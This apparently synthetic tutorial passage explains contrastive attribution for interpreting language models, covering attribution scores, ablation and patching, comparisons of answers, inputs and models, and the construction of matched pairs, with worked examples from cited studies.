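# Contrastive attribution in neural networks: isolating a factor by comparing an original and a counterfactual input

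## Attribution, comparison and causal effect: what the reader needs first

Contrastive attribution is a way to find which parts of a neural network respond to one property of an input. An analyst takes two inputs that differ in that property and as little else as possible, such as two sentences that are identical except that one has "he" and the other has "she". For each input, an attribution method assigns a number to each token, or to each internal part of the network, for how much of the output it accounts for. The analyst subtracts one set of numbers from the other and credits the difference to the property and to the parts of the network whose numbers changed.

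Contrastive attribution isolates a property of the input, the *factor*, by comparing an *original input* with a *counterfactual input*. The two inputs form a *matched pair* if they differ only in the factor. The technique belongs to interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. To use it on a language model, the reader needs some knowledge of what such a model computes and of how an attribution score differs from a causal effect.

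### What a transformer computes

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. Each layer then computes further vectors and adds them to these. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) named the running total at each token position the *residual stream*. It is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything that earlier layers have added, and it does no processing itself.

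Two sorts of component add to it. An attention head takes vectors from the current position and earlier ones, weights and transforms them, and adds the result at the current position, which is how information moves from one token to another. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on a single position: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies back to the original size. The numbers in the middle are the neurons. Heads in one layer run in parallel and their outputs simply add up, so the stream at the last position ends as

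$$z = x_0 + \sum_c v_c ,$$

where $x_0$ is the last token's initial vector and $v_c$ is the vector that component $c$ added there.

A final normalisation layer divides $z$ by its overall size $\sigma(z)$, and a projection turns the result into one raw score, a *logit*, for every token $w$ in the vocabulary:

$$\ell(w) = \frac{\langle z, u_w \rangle}{\sigma(z)} .$$

Here $u_w$ is a learned vector for token $w$. The formula uses RMSNorm, the simpler of the two common versions of normalization, in which $\sigma$ is the root mean square of the entries of $z$. The other version, LayerNorm, also subtracts the mean. The formula omits a learned gain on each dimension, which one can fold into $u_w$. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities for the next token. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves those probabilities unchanged, so a single logit has no absolute scale, and analysts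 often prefer the *logit difference* $y(x) = \ell(w_+) - \ell(w_-)$ between two candidate answers. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* works through a standard example, the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". The sensible next word is "Mary", so the logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

Without the division by $\sigma(z)$, the logit difference would be a sum with one term per component. But $\sigma$ depends on all the components together. The usual remedy is to hold $\sigma$ fixed at its value from the run. This choice matters more when comparing two runs, because each has its own value of $\sigma$.

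### Attribution scores

An *attribution score* is a number stating how much of an output a method credits to one input feature or component. For a component the simplest score comes straight from the sum above. Take the vector the component added and measure how far it points towards one answer and away from the other:

$$s_c(x) = \langle v_c(x), d \rangle, \qquad d = u_{w_+} - u_{w_-} .$$

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) calls this direct logit difference attribution. A positive score means that the component raised the logit of $w_+$ relative to that of the alternative token.

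Scores for input tokens are harder to get, because a token's influence passes through every layer. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) framed the problem in the way most later work follows. It scores an input $x$ relative to a *baseline* $\bar{x}$, a reference input that represents the absence of whatever one wants to explain. The paper suggests a black picture as the baseline for images and a vector of zeros for text. A method satisfies *completeness* if its scores $A_i$ add up to the model's output $F(x)$ minus its output at the baseline, $\sum_i A_i = F(x) - F(\bar{x})$.

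Gradient times input is the cheapest method. It multiplies each feature by the slope of the output with respect to that feature:

$$A_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i} .$$

A score based on the slope is not complete, as a one-variable network shows. Let $F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the score is zero, even though changing $x$, the only variable, from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1.

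Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, repairs this by averaging the slope along the straight line from baseline to input:

$$A_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average slope is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in output.

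Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes another route. It starts with the output as a stock of "relevance" and passes it backwards, layer by layer, dividing it at each step in proportion to what each input to the layer contributed. For a linear layer with weights $w_{ij}$ the rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{k} x_{k} w_{kj}}\, R_j .$$

If a unit computes $3x_1 + x_2$ with $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 4$, its value is 10, and a relevance of 10 splits into 6 for $x_1$ and 4 for $x_2$. The total relevance stays constant from layer to layer. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) stopped the procedure at an intermediate layer to score attention heads instead of words.

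This constancy of total relevance is easily lost in transformers. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) traced the failure of gradient times input to attention heads and LayerNorm, and proposed LRP rules that treat the attention weights and the normalising factor as constants. LRP variants still differ a good deal in how much relevance they keep. In tests on an image transformer, *HiLRP* (2026) found that a rule which also passes relevance through the attention weights kept only 0.29 of the total, while one that holds those weights fixed kept 0.82. The first rule was nevertheless better at locating the relevant part of the image. A method's name therefore doesn't guarantee completeness, and anyone who relies on completeness should add up the scores to check it.

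Completeness also fixes only the sum of the attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, whose output rises by 1 between the baseline $(0,0)$ and the input $(1,3)$. Integrated gradients assigns all of this increase to $x_1$, while a method based on Shapley values, which averages over the orders in which the variables can be switched on, assigns half to each. Both attributions are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues conclude that preferring either is somewhat subjective.

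### Ablation, patching and two kinds of effect

Attribution scores describe an unmodified run of the network. An intervention changes one of the network's internal values partway through a run and lets the rest of the computation continue. *Ablation* removes a component's output, for example by setting it to zero. *Patching* replaces the output with its value from another run, usually on a different input. Many papers call it "resample ablation" when the patch comes from a randomly chosen prompt. Ferrando and colleagues warn that setting outputs to zero can push the network into states it never reaches on real text, and that an effect measured there may mean little.

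With $\mathrm{do}(\cdot)$ marking the intervention, the *total effect* of a component is the change in the output when later components are free to respond:

$$\mathrm{TE}_c(x) = y(x) - y(x \mid \mathrm{do}(v_c = 0)) .$$

The *direct effect* is the part of a component's effect that reaches the logits through the residual stream without passing through later components. With $\sigma$ held fixed, it equals $s_c(x)/\sigma(z)$. The component score from the previous section is therefore a direct effect up to scale, and it leaves out whatever a head contributes through its effect on other heads.

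A component's total effect can be smaller than its direct effect, even though removing an important component might be expected to damage everything that depends on it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared the two in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's direct effect on the top answer, then its total effect when they replaced the layer's output with values from 15 other prompts. The direct effect was larger for most prompts and layers, and the two measures correlated poorly outside the late layers. This happened because later layers compensated for the change. For example, when they knocked out attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. This tendency of other parts to make up for a missing one is called *self-repair*.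 It appeared even though the model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables units during training and would have been the obvious explanation.

Ablation and patching can also disagree, because ablation sets a component's contribution to zero while patching replaces it with the component's value on the matched input. Suppose two heads each contribute −0.5 to a logit difference of −1 on one input, and +1 each on the matched input. Ablating either head leaves −0.5, so the answer stays the same. Patching either head from the matched input gives +0.5, so the answer flips. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that such cases exist for any number of components greater than one.

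### Why compare at all

For "Mary" to get a high logit in the John and Mary prompt, the model must raise names above other words, raise the names already in the sentence above other names, and raise "Mary" above "John". An attribution score computed for the logit of "Mary" on that prompt alone mixes all three contributions. Ferrando and colleagues note more generally that such scores mix overlapping influences, such as grammatical correctness and fit of meaning.

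Subtraction removes what the two inputs share. If a component's score is a shared part plus a part that depends on the factor, $s_c(x) = a_c + b_c(x)$, then the *attribution difference* between original input $x$ and counterfactual input $x'$ is

$$\Delta s_c = s_c(x) - s_c(x') = b_c(x) - b_c(x') ,$$

and $a_c$ is gone. Nanda reports a case with numbers. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, a fixed bias raises "John" over "Mary" by about 1 logit whatever the sentence, against a total logit difference of about 3. The bias is the same on both prompts of a pair and drops out of the comparison.

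*Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) shows the same thing inside the network. Tuomi gave the language model Phi-2 the prompts "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was", and projected the residual stream onto the vocabulary at each layer. At the intermediate layers, both prompts yielded the same filler, words like "not" and "more". The difference between the two streams yielded "fried", "crispy" and "delicious" from layer 8 onwards, and "grooming" and "Paw" in the opposite direction. The specific words are not stable, since five networks that differed only in their random starting point produced almost entirely different tokens for the same distinction.

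Both prompts in Nanda's comparison require a name to come next, so the cancellation also removes any information about how the model recognises this. The cancellation is exact only if the shared part is equal on the two inputs, which is not guaranteed in a nonlinear network.

Philosophers have long held that explanation works by comparison. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, Bas van Fraassen holds that to ask "why P?" is to ask why P occurred rather than some other member of a *contrast class*. For example, "Why is this conductor warped?" can mean why it is warped when another conductor is straight, or why it is warped now when it was straight before, and the answers differ. Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine came this year and not in other years,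 but not why it struck India and not another country with the same drought. A failure to keep food reserves might explain that. On Lipton's account, an explanation of "why P rather than Q?" cites a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q.

*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) applies contrastive explanation to classifiers. Applying for a job is one cause of a candidate being hired, but rejected candidates also applied, so the application doesn't explain why the candidate was hired rather than rejected. If the alternative is hiring a rival with the same degree, the degree doesn't explain the choice either. The alternative can be another answer, another input or another model, and which one is chosen also affects the explanation.

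Lipton also describes an ideal experiment, which would compare an instance as it is with the same instance as it would have been otherwise. Nobody can observe a patient who both has and lacks a disease, so medical researchers compare the patient with a similar one instead. An analyst can come much closer to the ideal with a neural network by running the same weights on an edited input.

But a contrast makes a question more precise without answering it. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that van Fraassen's theory puts no limit on what may count as relevant, so the positions of the planets could "explain" the time of a death. Lipton also concedes that two real cases seldom differ in just one cause. Both problems apply to attribution differences, since a change in score need not identify a cause and editing a sentence rarely changes only one thing about it.

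### Three claims

An analysis usually ends with three claims: that the edit changed the output, that the factor within the edit caused the change, and that a particular component carried the effect. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) separates these claims in an experiment on the model Pythia-410M. Each prompt contains 200 symbols, each a B or a C, and the measured output is the logit difference between two answer words, neither of them correct. The edit changes the mix from 50 Bs and 150 Cs to 150 Bs and 50 Cs.

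Running the model on both the original and edited prompts and subtracting one result from the other shows whether the edit changed the output. The logit difference changed by 0.239 when all the Bs came first, and by 3.184 on average when the symbols were in random order. This measures the change for a given pair of prompts, but not how far it extends to other prompts.

It is less clear whether the *number* of Bs caused the change in output, because changing the count also changes which positions hold a B, as Li and colleagues point out. When they kept the counts equal and changed only the order, the output still moved by between 0.321 and 1.846. Even the smallest of these shifts is larger than the count effect with the Bs in front. Attributing the change to the count requires further comparisons that vary position while holding the count fixed.

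The claim about components is the most demanding. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) introduced *causal mediation analysis* to language models. In its terms, the edit is the treatment and the component is the mediator. A drug may help a patient directly and also by changing how much aspirin the patient takes. The part of the benefit that comes through the aspirin is the drug's indirect effect. Likewise, the part of an edit's effect that comes through an attention head is the *edit's* indirect effect, which is easy to confuse with the *head's* direct effect on the logits.

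Li and colleagues rank heads by attribution difference and then intervene on them, because they do not assume that a head's score equals the effect of changing it. With the Bs in front, ablating a single head removed 90.6% of the count effect, compared with 2.0% for randomly chosen heads from the same layer. With the Cs in front, ablating twelve heads together removed only 65.5%. A drop after ablation might reflect mere disruption, so they also patched the selected heads with average outputs from the opposite count. With the Bs in front, patching the single head reproduced the count effect almost completely, scoring 0.974 where 1 is an exact match. All the other components were still running, so this result does not prove that the head could produce the effect alone.

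## Choosing what to compare: two answers, two inputs or two models

A contrast needs two sets of scores. An analyst can get them from two inputs, from two answers to the same input, or from two versions of a model run on the same input. Each comparison is suited to a different question and leaves different factors uncontrolled. Comparing answers is the easiest to set up because it takes only one run of the model.

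### Two answers to one input

Given the text "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) found that gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the token just before the prediction, which here is "from". That token matters because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" have the same ending. The word "dog" stood out when they asked why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying", and "stop" stood out when the alternative was "walking". They call the predicted token the *target* and the alternative the *foil*. Jacovi and colleagues had earlier contrasted labels in the same way for text classifiers.

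Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, write the contrastive score of token $i$ as

$$S^{\text{contrast}}_i = S^{\text{target}}_i - S^{\text{foil}}_i .$$

Yin and Neubig work in the other order. They subtract the model's output for the foil, $q_f$, from its output for the target, $q_t$, and attribute the result. Both routes give the same scores if the method is linear in the output, meaning that the scores for a difference of two outputs equal the difference of their scores. Gradient times input has this property because differentiation does:

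$$x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i}(q_t - q_f) = x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i} q_t - x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i} q_f .$$

Erasure sets one token's vector to zero and records the change in output. Applying it to the logit difference gives the same result as applying it to each answer's logit and subtracting. The same is true of integrated gradients if both answers share a baseline, and of LRP if its rules divide relevance in the same proportions whichever output it starts from. In all these cases, it is enough to attribute the logit difference once.

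The equality fails once a method takes norms or absolute values. Suppose a token's gradient is $(3, 0)$ for the target and $(0, 3)$ for the foil. Each has an absolute sum of 3, so subtracting the scores gives 0, but the gradient of the difference is $(3, -3)$, which scores 6. A norm is also never negative, so it can't show which answer a token favours. Yin and Neubig left the gradient norm out of their user study partly for this reason.

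Rescaling each set of scores before subtracting causes a different problem. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh do this for integrated gradients and KernelSHAP, a method that fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one input. They divide each answer's scores by the Euclidean norm of those scores. If two tokens score $(4, 3)$ for the target and $(0, 1)$ for the foil, plain subtraction gives $(4, 2)$, so both tokens favour the target. After division the scores are $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the difference is $(0.8, -0.4)$. The second token now appears to favour the foil, and the sum of the differences no longer reflects the logit difference.

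Yin and Neubig tested contrastive scores on BLiMP, a dataset that pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word "teenagers" rules out "herself", so a good explanation should score it highly. Across 12 such patterns, contrastive scores generally identified the deciding word better than ordinary scores in both GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. Ordinary scores did not always beat random numbers. For most methods, the advantage of contrastive scores grew with the distance between the deciding word and the prediction. Ten graduate students then used the scores to guess which of two words GPT-2 had favoured. They were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with gradient times input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. The benefit of the contrast was statistically significant but small.

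Agreement with grammar is weak evidence about the model, which might choose the right pronoun some other way. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh therefore tested contrastive scores by masking the highest-scoring tokens, having a second language model fill the gaps, and masking more until the first model changed its answer. On movie-review sentiment with a fine-tuned Gemma-2b, changing the answer required masking an average of 33.5% of the tokens with the gradient norm, 40.5% with gradient times input, 45.7% with integrated gradients and 44.6% with random selection. The rescaling may explain why integrated gradients did no better than chance, as may the coarse, five-step approximation of its integral. The gradient norm's result suggests that a score without a sign can find the tokens that matter, though it doesn't show which answer they support.

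### One answer against all the others

When the question names no particular alternative, a class can be compared with the other classes. In *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), Wang and Wang object to scoring one class of an image classifier alone. In a linear model, adding the same amount to a feature's weight for every class changes the feature's score for each class without changing the classification. Comparing the classes removes this arbitrariness.

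Subtracting the plain average of the other classes does little when there are many of them. With 200 bird species, the resulting heatmap looks almost the same as one with no contrast. Subtracting only the strongest competitor ignores the remaining classes and makes the heatmaps for the two most likely classes exact negatives of each other. Wang and Wang instead weight each of the other classes by its predicted probability. They show that back-propagating from the softmax probability instead of the logit applies this weighting automatically.

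The derivation is short. Let $y_k$ be the logit of class $k$ and $p_k$ its probability. Differentiating the softmax gives $\partial p_t / \partial y_t = p_t(1-p_t)$ for the target class and $\partial p_t / \partial y_s = -p_t p_s$ for any other class $s$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla p_t = p_t(1-p_t)\Big[\nabla y_t - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s \nabla y_s\Big], \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{p_s}{1-p_t} .$$

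The weights $\alpha_s$ are the probabilities of the other classes, scaled up to sum to 1. If three classes have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the gradient contrasts the likeliest class with a mixture of 75% of the next class and 25% of the last. Including the target in the average changes only the size of the result, since

$$\nabla y_t - \sum_k p_k \nabla y_k = (1-p_t)\Big[\nabla y_t - \sum_{s\neq t}\alpha_s \nabla y_s\Big].$$

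Back-propagating from the probability therefore contrasts a class with the probability-weighted average of all classes.

The factor $p_t(1-p_t)$ multiplies every score for one input equally, so it doesn't change their relative sizes, but it varies between inputs. It is 0.25 when the model gives the target a probability of 0.5 and 0.0099 at a probability of 0.99, so scores can shrink 25-fold just because the model has become more confident. Attributing the log probability removes $p_t$ but leaves $1-p_t$. Attributing logits is better if the analyst also wants to compare inputs.

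Wang and Wang tested the weighting with GradCAM, which scores regions of an image from the gradients at a late layer of a convolutional network. They used bird photographs for which the network gave substantial probability to two species. They kept only the regions with positive scores for one species, then measured that species' probability relative to the other. The runner-up's relative probability rose from 0.290 to 0.406 with ordinary scores and to 0.776 with weighted scores.

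Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiment with their own code and got 0.461 and 0.759 from a starting value of 0.288. They reproduced the main numerical results, but their heatmaps looked different, and they found that the original paper had an incorrect equation and a wrong setting for the size of the image changes. They also point out that the result is unsurprising, since scores derived from the probability should do best on a test that measures changes in probability.

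They found a more important practical limit when one class dominated, with an average probability of 0.985. Keeping the positive regions then gave nearly the same result with either method (0.981 and 0.979), although the weighted version was still better at finding regions that counted against the class. On vision transformers, GradCAM mostly produced heatmaps unrelated to the image, with or without the contrast. A method that traces attention back through the layers worked better, and the contrast added detail to its heatmaps when two classes were close.

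### Finding a foil for a real mistake

Benchmark failures seldom come with an obvious foil. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected wrong answers from small Qwen3 language models and searched each one for a pair of tokens to compare. They looked for the earliest token that made the answer go wrong. Four language models each proposed a candidate, and human annotators checked the cases where at least two models agreed.

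The foil had to pass a stricter test, in which replacing the target with it led the model back to a correct answer. Tan and colleagues chose the highest-ranked token that did so from the failing model's top ten. If none did, they tried a larger model of the same family, and if that failed too, they chose a foil by hand. They also required the target's logit in the failing model to exceed the foil's by more than 1, which corresponds to odds of more than about 2.7 to 1.

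These conditions held for only 17.0% of failures on GAIA2 (long tasks for AI agents), 19.6% on EvalPlus (coding), 20.8% on IFEval (following instructions) and 40.7% on MATH. About two thirds of the failures on GAIA2 and IFEval had no foil, and 43.3% of those on EvalPlus had no identifiable target, which ruled them out. The findings therefore apply to mistakes that changing one token can repair, which are a minority and may well be the simpler ones. The choice among plausible foils seems to matter less. In 12 cases where Tan and colleagues tried three other foils, an average of 7.5 of the ten highest-scoring tokens stayed the same.

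They attributed the logit difference to the input tokens with AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers. One prompt asked for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas. After "In the land of thy golden halls", the smallest model gave a comma a higher logit than "and". The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against the comma, but its score was not negative in this model, though it was clearly negative in one about seven times larger. Too little weight on a relevant token, as in the smallest model, was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks.

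Scores on input tokens alone suggested an explanation for most of the clean cases on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus. For some of the others, Tan and colleagues traced relevance through the layers. One model had to repeat a request and then answer it, starting with a double angle bracket. It wrote "First" instead, the opening word of an instruction it had already carried out. The bracket's relevance rose above that of "First" at layer 16, but several large contributions in later layers left "First" with the higher relevance.

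On MATH, a substantial fraction of cases remained unexplained by either analysis. In one, the model correctly began $(1.0175)^{20} \approx 1.4$ but then produced "0" instead of the correct "1" as the next digit. An arithmetic mistake like this can't be attributed to any token in the prompt. Tan and colleagues suggest that explaining it may require tracing individual neurons.

These classifications depend on human readers, who often disagreed. Before discussing their definitions, the two annotators agreed in 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark, on whether the scores explained the failure. Afterwards, they agreed in 88% of the EvalPlus cases they checked. A more objective test masked the highest-scoring tokens in 60 failures. The model switched from its wrong token to a different one in every case, after an average of 1.7 masked tokens, compared with 3.7 for a plain gradient. But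 the new token can also be wrong, and the comparison lacks a baseline of randomly masked tokens.

### Contrasts between groups of people

Questions about bias supply their own pair of answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Devil Is in the Neurons*, gave masked language models, which fill in blanks, sentences such as "The gender of this lonely person is" followed by a blank. They then attributed the gap between the probabilities of "female" and "male" to individual neurons. Their method, *integrated gap gradients*, applies integrated gradients to this gap, with the neuron's activation running from 0 to its actual value $\bar{w}$:

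$$\mathrm{IG}^2(w) = \bar{w}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha\bar{w})}{\partial w}\,d\alpha, \qquad F(w) = \big|P(d_1 \mid w) - P(d_2 \mid w)\big| .$$

Here $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the two groups. Liu and colleagues speak of a "logits gap", but the formula uses probabilities.

Because only one neuron varies, the integral equals $F(\bar{w}) - F(0)$, the change in the gap from setting the neuron to zero. The score is therefore already a total effect, apart from the error of approximating the integral in 20 steps. Because of the absolute value, a positive score means that the neuron widens the gap, whichever group benefits.

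Suppressing the highest-scoring neurons reduced the gap between "female" and "male" by 23% on prompts with negative adjectives, and doubling their activations increased it by 29%. Changing randomly chosen neurons had little effect. Since each score already measures the effect of zeroing one neuron, the suppression test mainly checks whether these effects persist when the neurons are zeroed together.

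Liu and colleagues also compared the contrast with finding the neurons behind each group's probability separately and suppressing them all. In the language model RoBERTa, suppressing the separately found neurons lowered the share of stereotypical choices from 62.5% to 53.8%, where 50% would be neutral. But the model then preferred a meaningful sentence to a nonsensical one only 30.6% of the time, down from 91.7%. Suppressing the neurons behind the gap between the two probabilities lowered the stereotype share less, to 57.4%, but kept the preference for meaningful sentences at 91.4%. Neurons that help to name any group contribute to both probabilities, so the subtraction mostly removes them from the set to be suppressed. The separate searches probably also selected more neurons, which would account for some of the damage.

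In *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026) extended the method to three instruction-tuned models and four languages. They dropped the absolute value and subtracted the probability of the less stereotypical answer from that of the more stereotypical one, so a high score marks a neuron that pushes the model towards the stereotype. Suppressing the selected neurons lowered a standard bias score by 85% in Llama-3.1-8B, 26% in Olmo-3-7B and 22% in Gemma-3-4b. Suppressing neurons chosen by how selectively they fire on biased text lowered it by only 1% to 20%. But the bias score only compares how often the model picks the stereotyped person with how often it picks the other person when the correct answer is "unknown". A damaged model that chose at random would score zero, so a lower score doesn't by itself show that the model still works.

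### Two inputs, one measure of the answer

Gamboa and colleagues took their material from pairs of sentences, such as "Women are always too sensitive about things" and the same sentence about men. They blanked out the word that differs and treated the two versions as two answers. An analyst could instead give the model both sentences and measure the same output after each, such as the logit difference between two possible next words. If the scores are linear in the output, a component's attribution difference then contains both comparisons. With $w_+$ and $w_-$ for the two words, it is

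$$\Delta s_c = \big[s_c(x; w_+) - s_c(x; w_-)\big] - \big[s_c(x'; w_+) - s_c(x'; w_-)\big] .$$

Each bracket compares two answers, and the subtraction between them compares two inputs.

Comparing two inputs cancels preferences that don't depend on the factor, such as the fixed bias towards "John" over "Mary" that Nanda found in GPT-2 Small. Comparing the two names as answers to a single prompt can't remove that bias, because the bias is part of the difference being measured.

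An input contrast can also separate the properties of one word. When the foil is "crying", the word "dog" gets a high score, but that score is for the whole word, so it doesn't show whether the model relies on the kind of animal, on the fact that it is an animal, or on how often "dog" and "barking" occur together. Replacing "dog" with "cat", while still comparing "barking" with "crying", tests whether the kind of animal matters. The replacement also changes the word's frequency and associations, and control edits can help measure how much these side effects contribute.

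A component's constant contribution cancels only if we use the same measure on both inputs. Suppose a component always adds −1 to the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". If we measure that logit difference on both prompts, the component's attribution difference is $-1 - (-1) = 0$. Many analysts prefer to measure the logit of the correct name minus that of the incorrect one, and on the swapped prompt the correct name is "John". The component then contributes −1 on the original prompt and +1 on the counterfactual, and the difference of −2 makes a constant bias look like a response to the factor.

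Input contrasts are harder to construct than output contrasts. Tan and colleagues chose to compare answers partly because a suitable second prompt is hard to write for real failures. Their GAIA2 prompts averaged more than 12,000 tokens, and changing a fact near the start of such a prompt may make later steps of the task inconsistent with the new fact.

### Two models, one input

An analyst can hold the input fixed and compare models to find out what training changed. Tan and colleagues tested 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on the instruction-following failures of the smallest version, which has 0.6 billion parameters. The larger models mostly preferred the correct token. In them, unlike in the smallest model, the part of the prompt that stated the instruction counted clearly against the wrong token. Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models improve in the intended way instead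 of exploiting spurious cues.

Some of this shift follows from arithmetic. Relevance scores add up at least roughly to the logit difference, so when a model's preference changes, their sum must also change sign. Only the way the scores are divided among parts of the prompt is new information. In the corrected cases, all three parts (the instruction, the task and the answer so far) counted against the wrong token. This is consistent with closer attention to the instruction, but it doesn't show that the instruction in particular made the difference. The cases were also chosen because the smallest model failed on them, which favours any other model in the comparison.

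Models of different sizes don't have matching components, so comparisons between them are limited to input tokens or coarse summaries. An edited copy of a model keeps the original's architecture, so one can compare their parts directly. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) use the editing method MEMIT to change one fact in the weights of the language model Gemma-2-2B, for example moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. They then run the same prompt through the original and edited models and look for parts whose role has changed.

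Friedman and Song define these parts with a *cross-layer transcoder*, a separately trained network that approximates the model's MLP layers with a large set of features, few of which are active at once. They use it to build an attribution graph for each model. The graph's nodes include each active feature at each token position. A node "appeared" if its feature is active only after the edit and "disappeared" if it is active only before. They then rank the nodes by how much each one's influence on the answer changed.

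Without further filtering, this comparison does little to isolate the edit's effect. Across 500 edits, 94.4% of the nodes in the edited model's graph counted as having appeared, and 27.2% of those in the original graph as having disappeared. Friedman and Song added a *null floor*. They measured how far activations moved on prompts about other subjects with the same original answer, such as other places in Paris, which the edit should not affect. They kept only nodes whose activations moved further than those of 99% of nodes on these prompts, which reduced the shares to 14.0% and 3.2%. Most of the apparent change was therefore no larger than what the edit caused on unrelated facts. The number of nodes kept depends on the 99% threshold, which they did not tune systematically.

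The surviving nodes often make sense. In the Eiffel Tower example, the highest-ranked feature that disappeared is most active on text about the Grand Palais in Paris, and the highest-ranked one that appeared is most active on phrases like "in Rome, Italy". Others relate to the French Revolution, Roman mythology and the papacy. But some high-ranking features recurred across a dozen unrelated edits and had no clear meaning. Two of these are in the layers and at the word that MEMIT changes, so they probably reflect the editing method rather than the fact. Counting how many edits a feature recurs in is a simple way to spot such features.

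Interventions gave mixed support. For 24 edits, Friedman and Song patched the top 5% of nodes into the unedited model. As a baseline, they used the same number of nodes chosen only by their influence on the relevant answer, which doesn't require comparing models.

| Effect on the answer's logit | Null floor | Circuit-Diff | Influence alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the new answer | No | 9.98 | 5.90 |
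| Raising the new answer | Yes | 8.16 | 4.94 |
| Lowering the old answer | No | −42.4 | −41.3 |
| Lowering the old answer | Yes | −24.8 | −35.3 |

Comparing the models helped find nodes that promote the new answer. For suppressing the old answer, the comparison made no real difference without the floor and did worse with it, so an analyst could have found those nodes in the original model's graph. When Friedman and Song patched nodes one at a time, influence alone usually did better on both tasks. They also tried activations up to eight times the normal level and reported the best setting for each group. The results therefore show that the nodes can steer the answer, but not that the edit works through them.

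Two design choices make the attribution differences harder to interpret. Friedman and Song measure influence on "Paris" in the original model and on "Rome" in the edited one. As with the names "Mary" and "John", changing the answer along with the model mixes two contrasts, and scoring "Rome" in both models would separate them. The transcoder was also trained only on the original model. After an edit, the stricter of two measures of how well its features explain the computation fell by about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact but barely changed on other prompts. Fine-tuning the transcoder on the edited model did not fix this. The features are therefore least reliable for the fact under study, and they may miss some of what changed.

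The choice among these comparisons depends on what the analyst wants to explain.

| Question | Compare | Keep fixed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why this answer rather than that one? | Two answers, by attributing their logit difference | Input, model | Retains any constant preference for one answer |
| Why this answer rather than any other? | One answer with all others, by attributing its probability | Input, model | Scores shrink as the model becomes more confident |
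| Which components respond to this property of the input? | Two inputs | Model, measure of the answer | The edit may change more than the property |
| What did training or an edit change? | Two models | Input, measure of the answer | Components may not correspond between models |

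## Building matched pairs and control edits

Matched pairs are hard to write because differences that a human reader would overlook, such as a missing capital letter, can strongly affect a language model's output. Careful wording removes many of these differences. To account for the rest, the analyst needs *control edits*, which change the text by a similar amount but leave the factor alone, to measure how much an edit of that size moves the scores.

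### Writing a pair

The simplest way to make a counterfactual input is to replace one word with another of the same kind, such as "France" with "Japan". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares this with the older technique of adding random noise to the word's vector. Replacement leaves two ordinary prompts, either of which can serve as the original. Noise disrupts everything about the word instead of changing one property, and its effect depends heavily on its strength. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that with slightly less noise than usual, the model can still recover the right answer.

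The replacement also determines which factors cancel out of the comparison. According to the same guide, patching with a pair that swaps Angela Merkel for Joe Biden will find components that distinguish the two people but miss those that detect a political leader or prepare to name a country.

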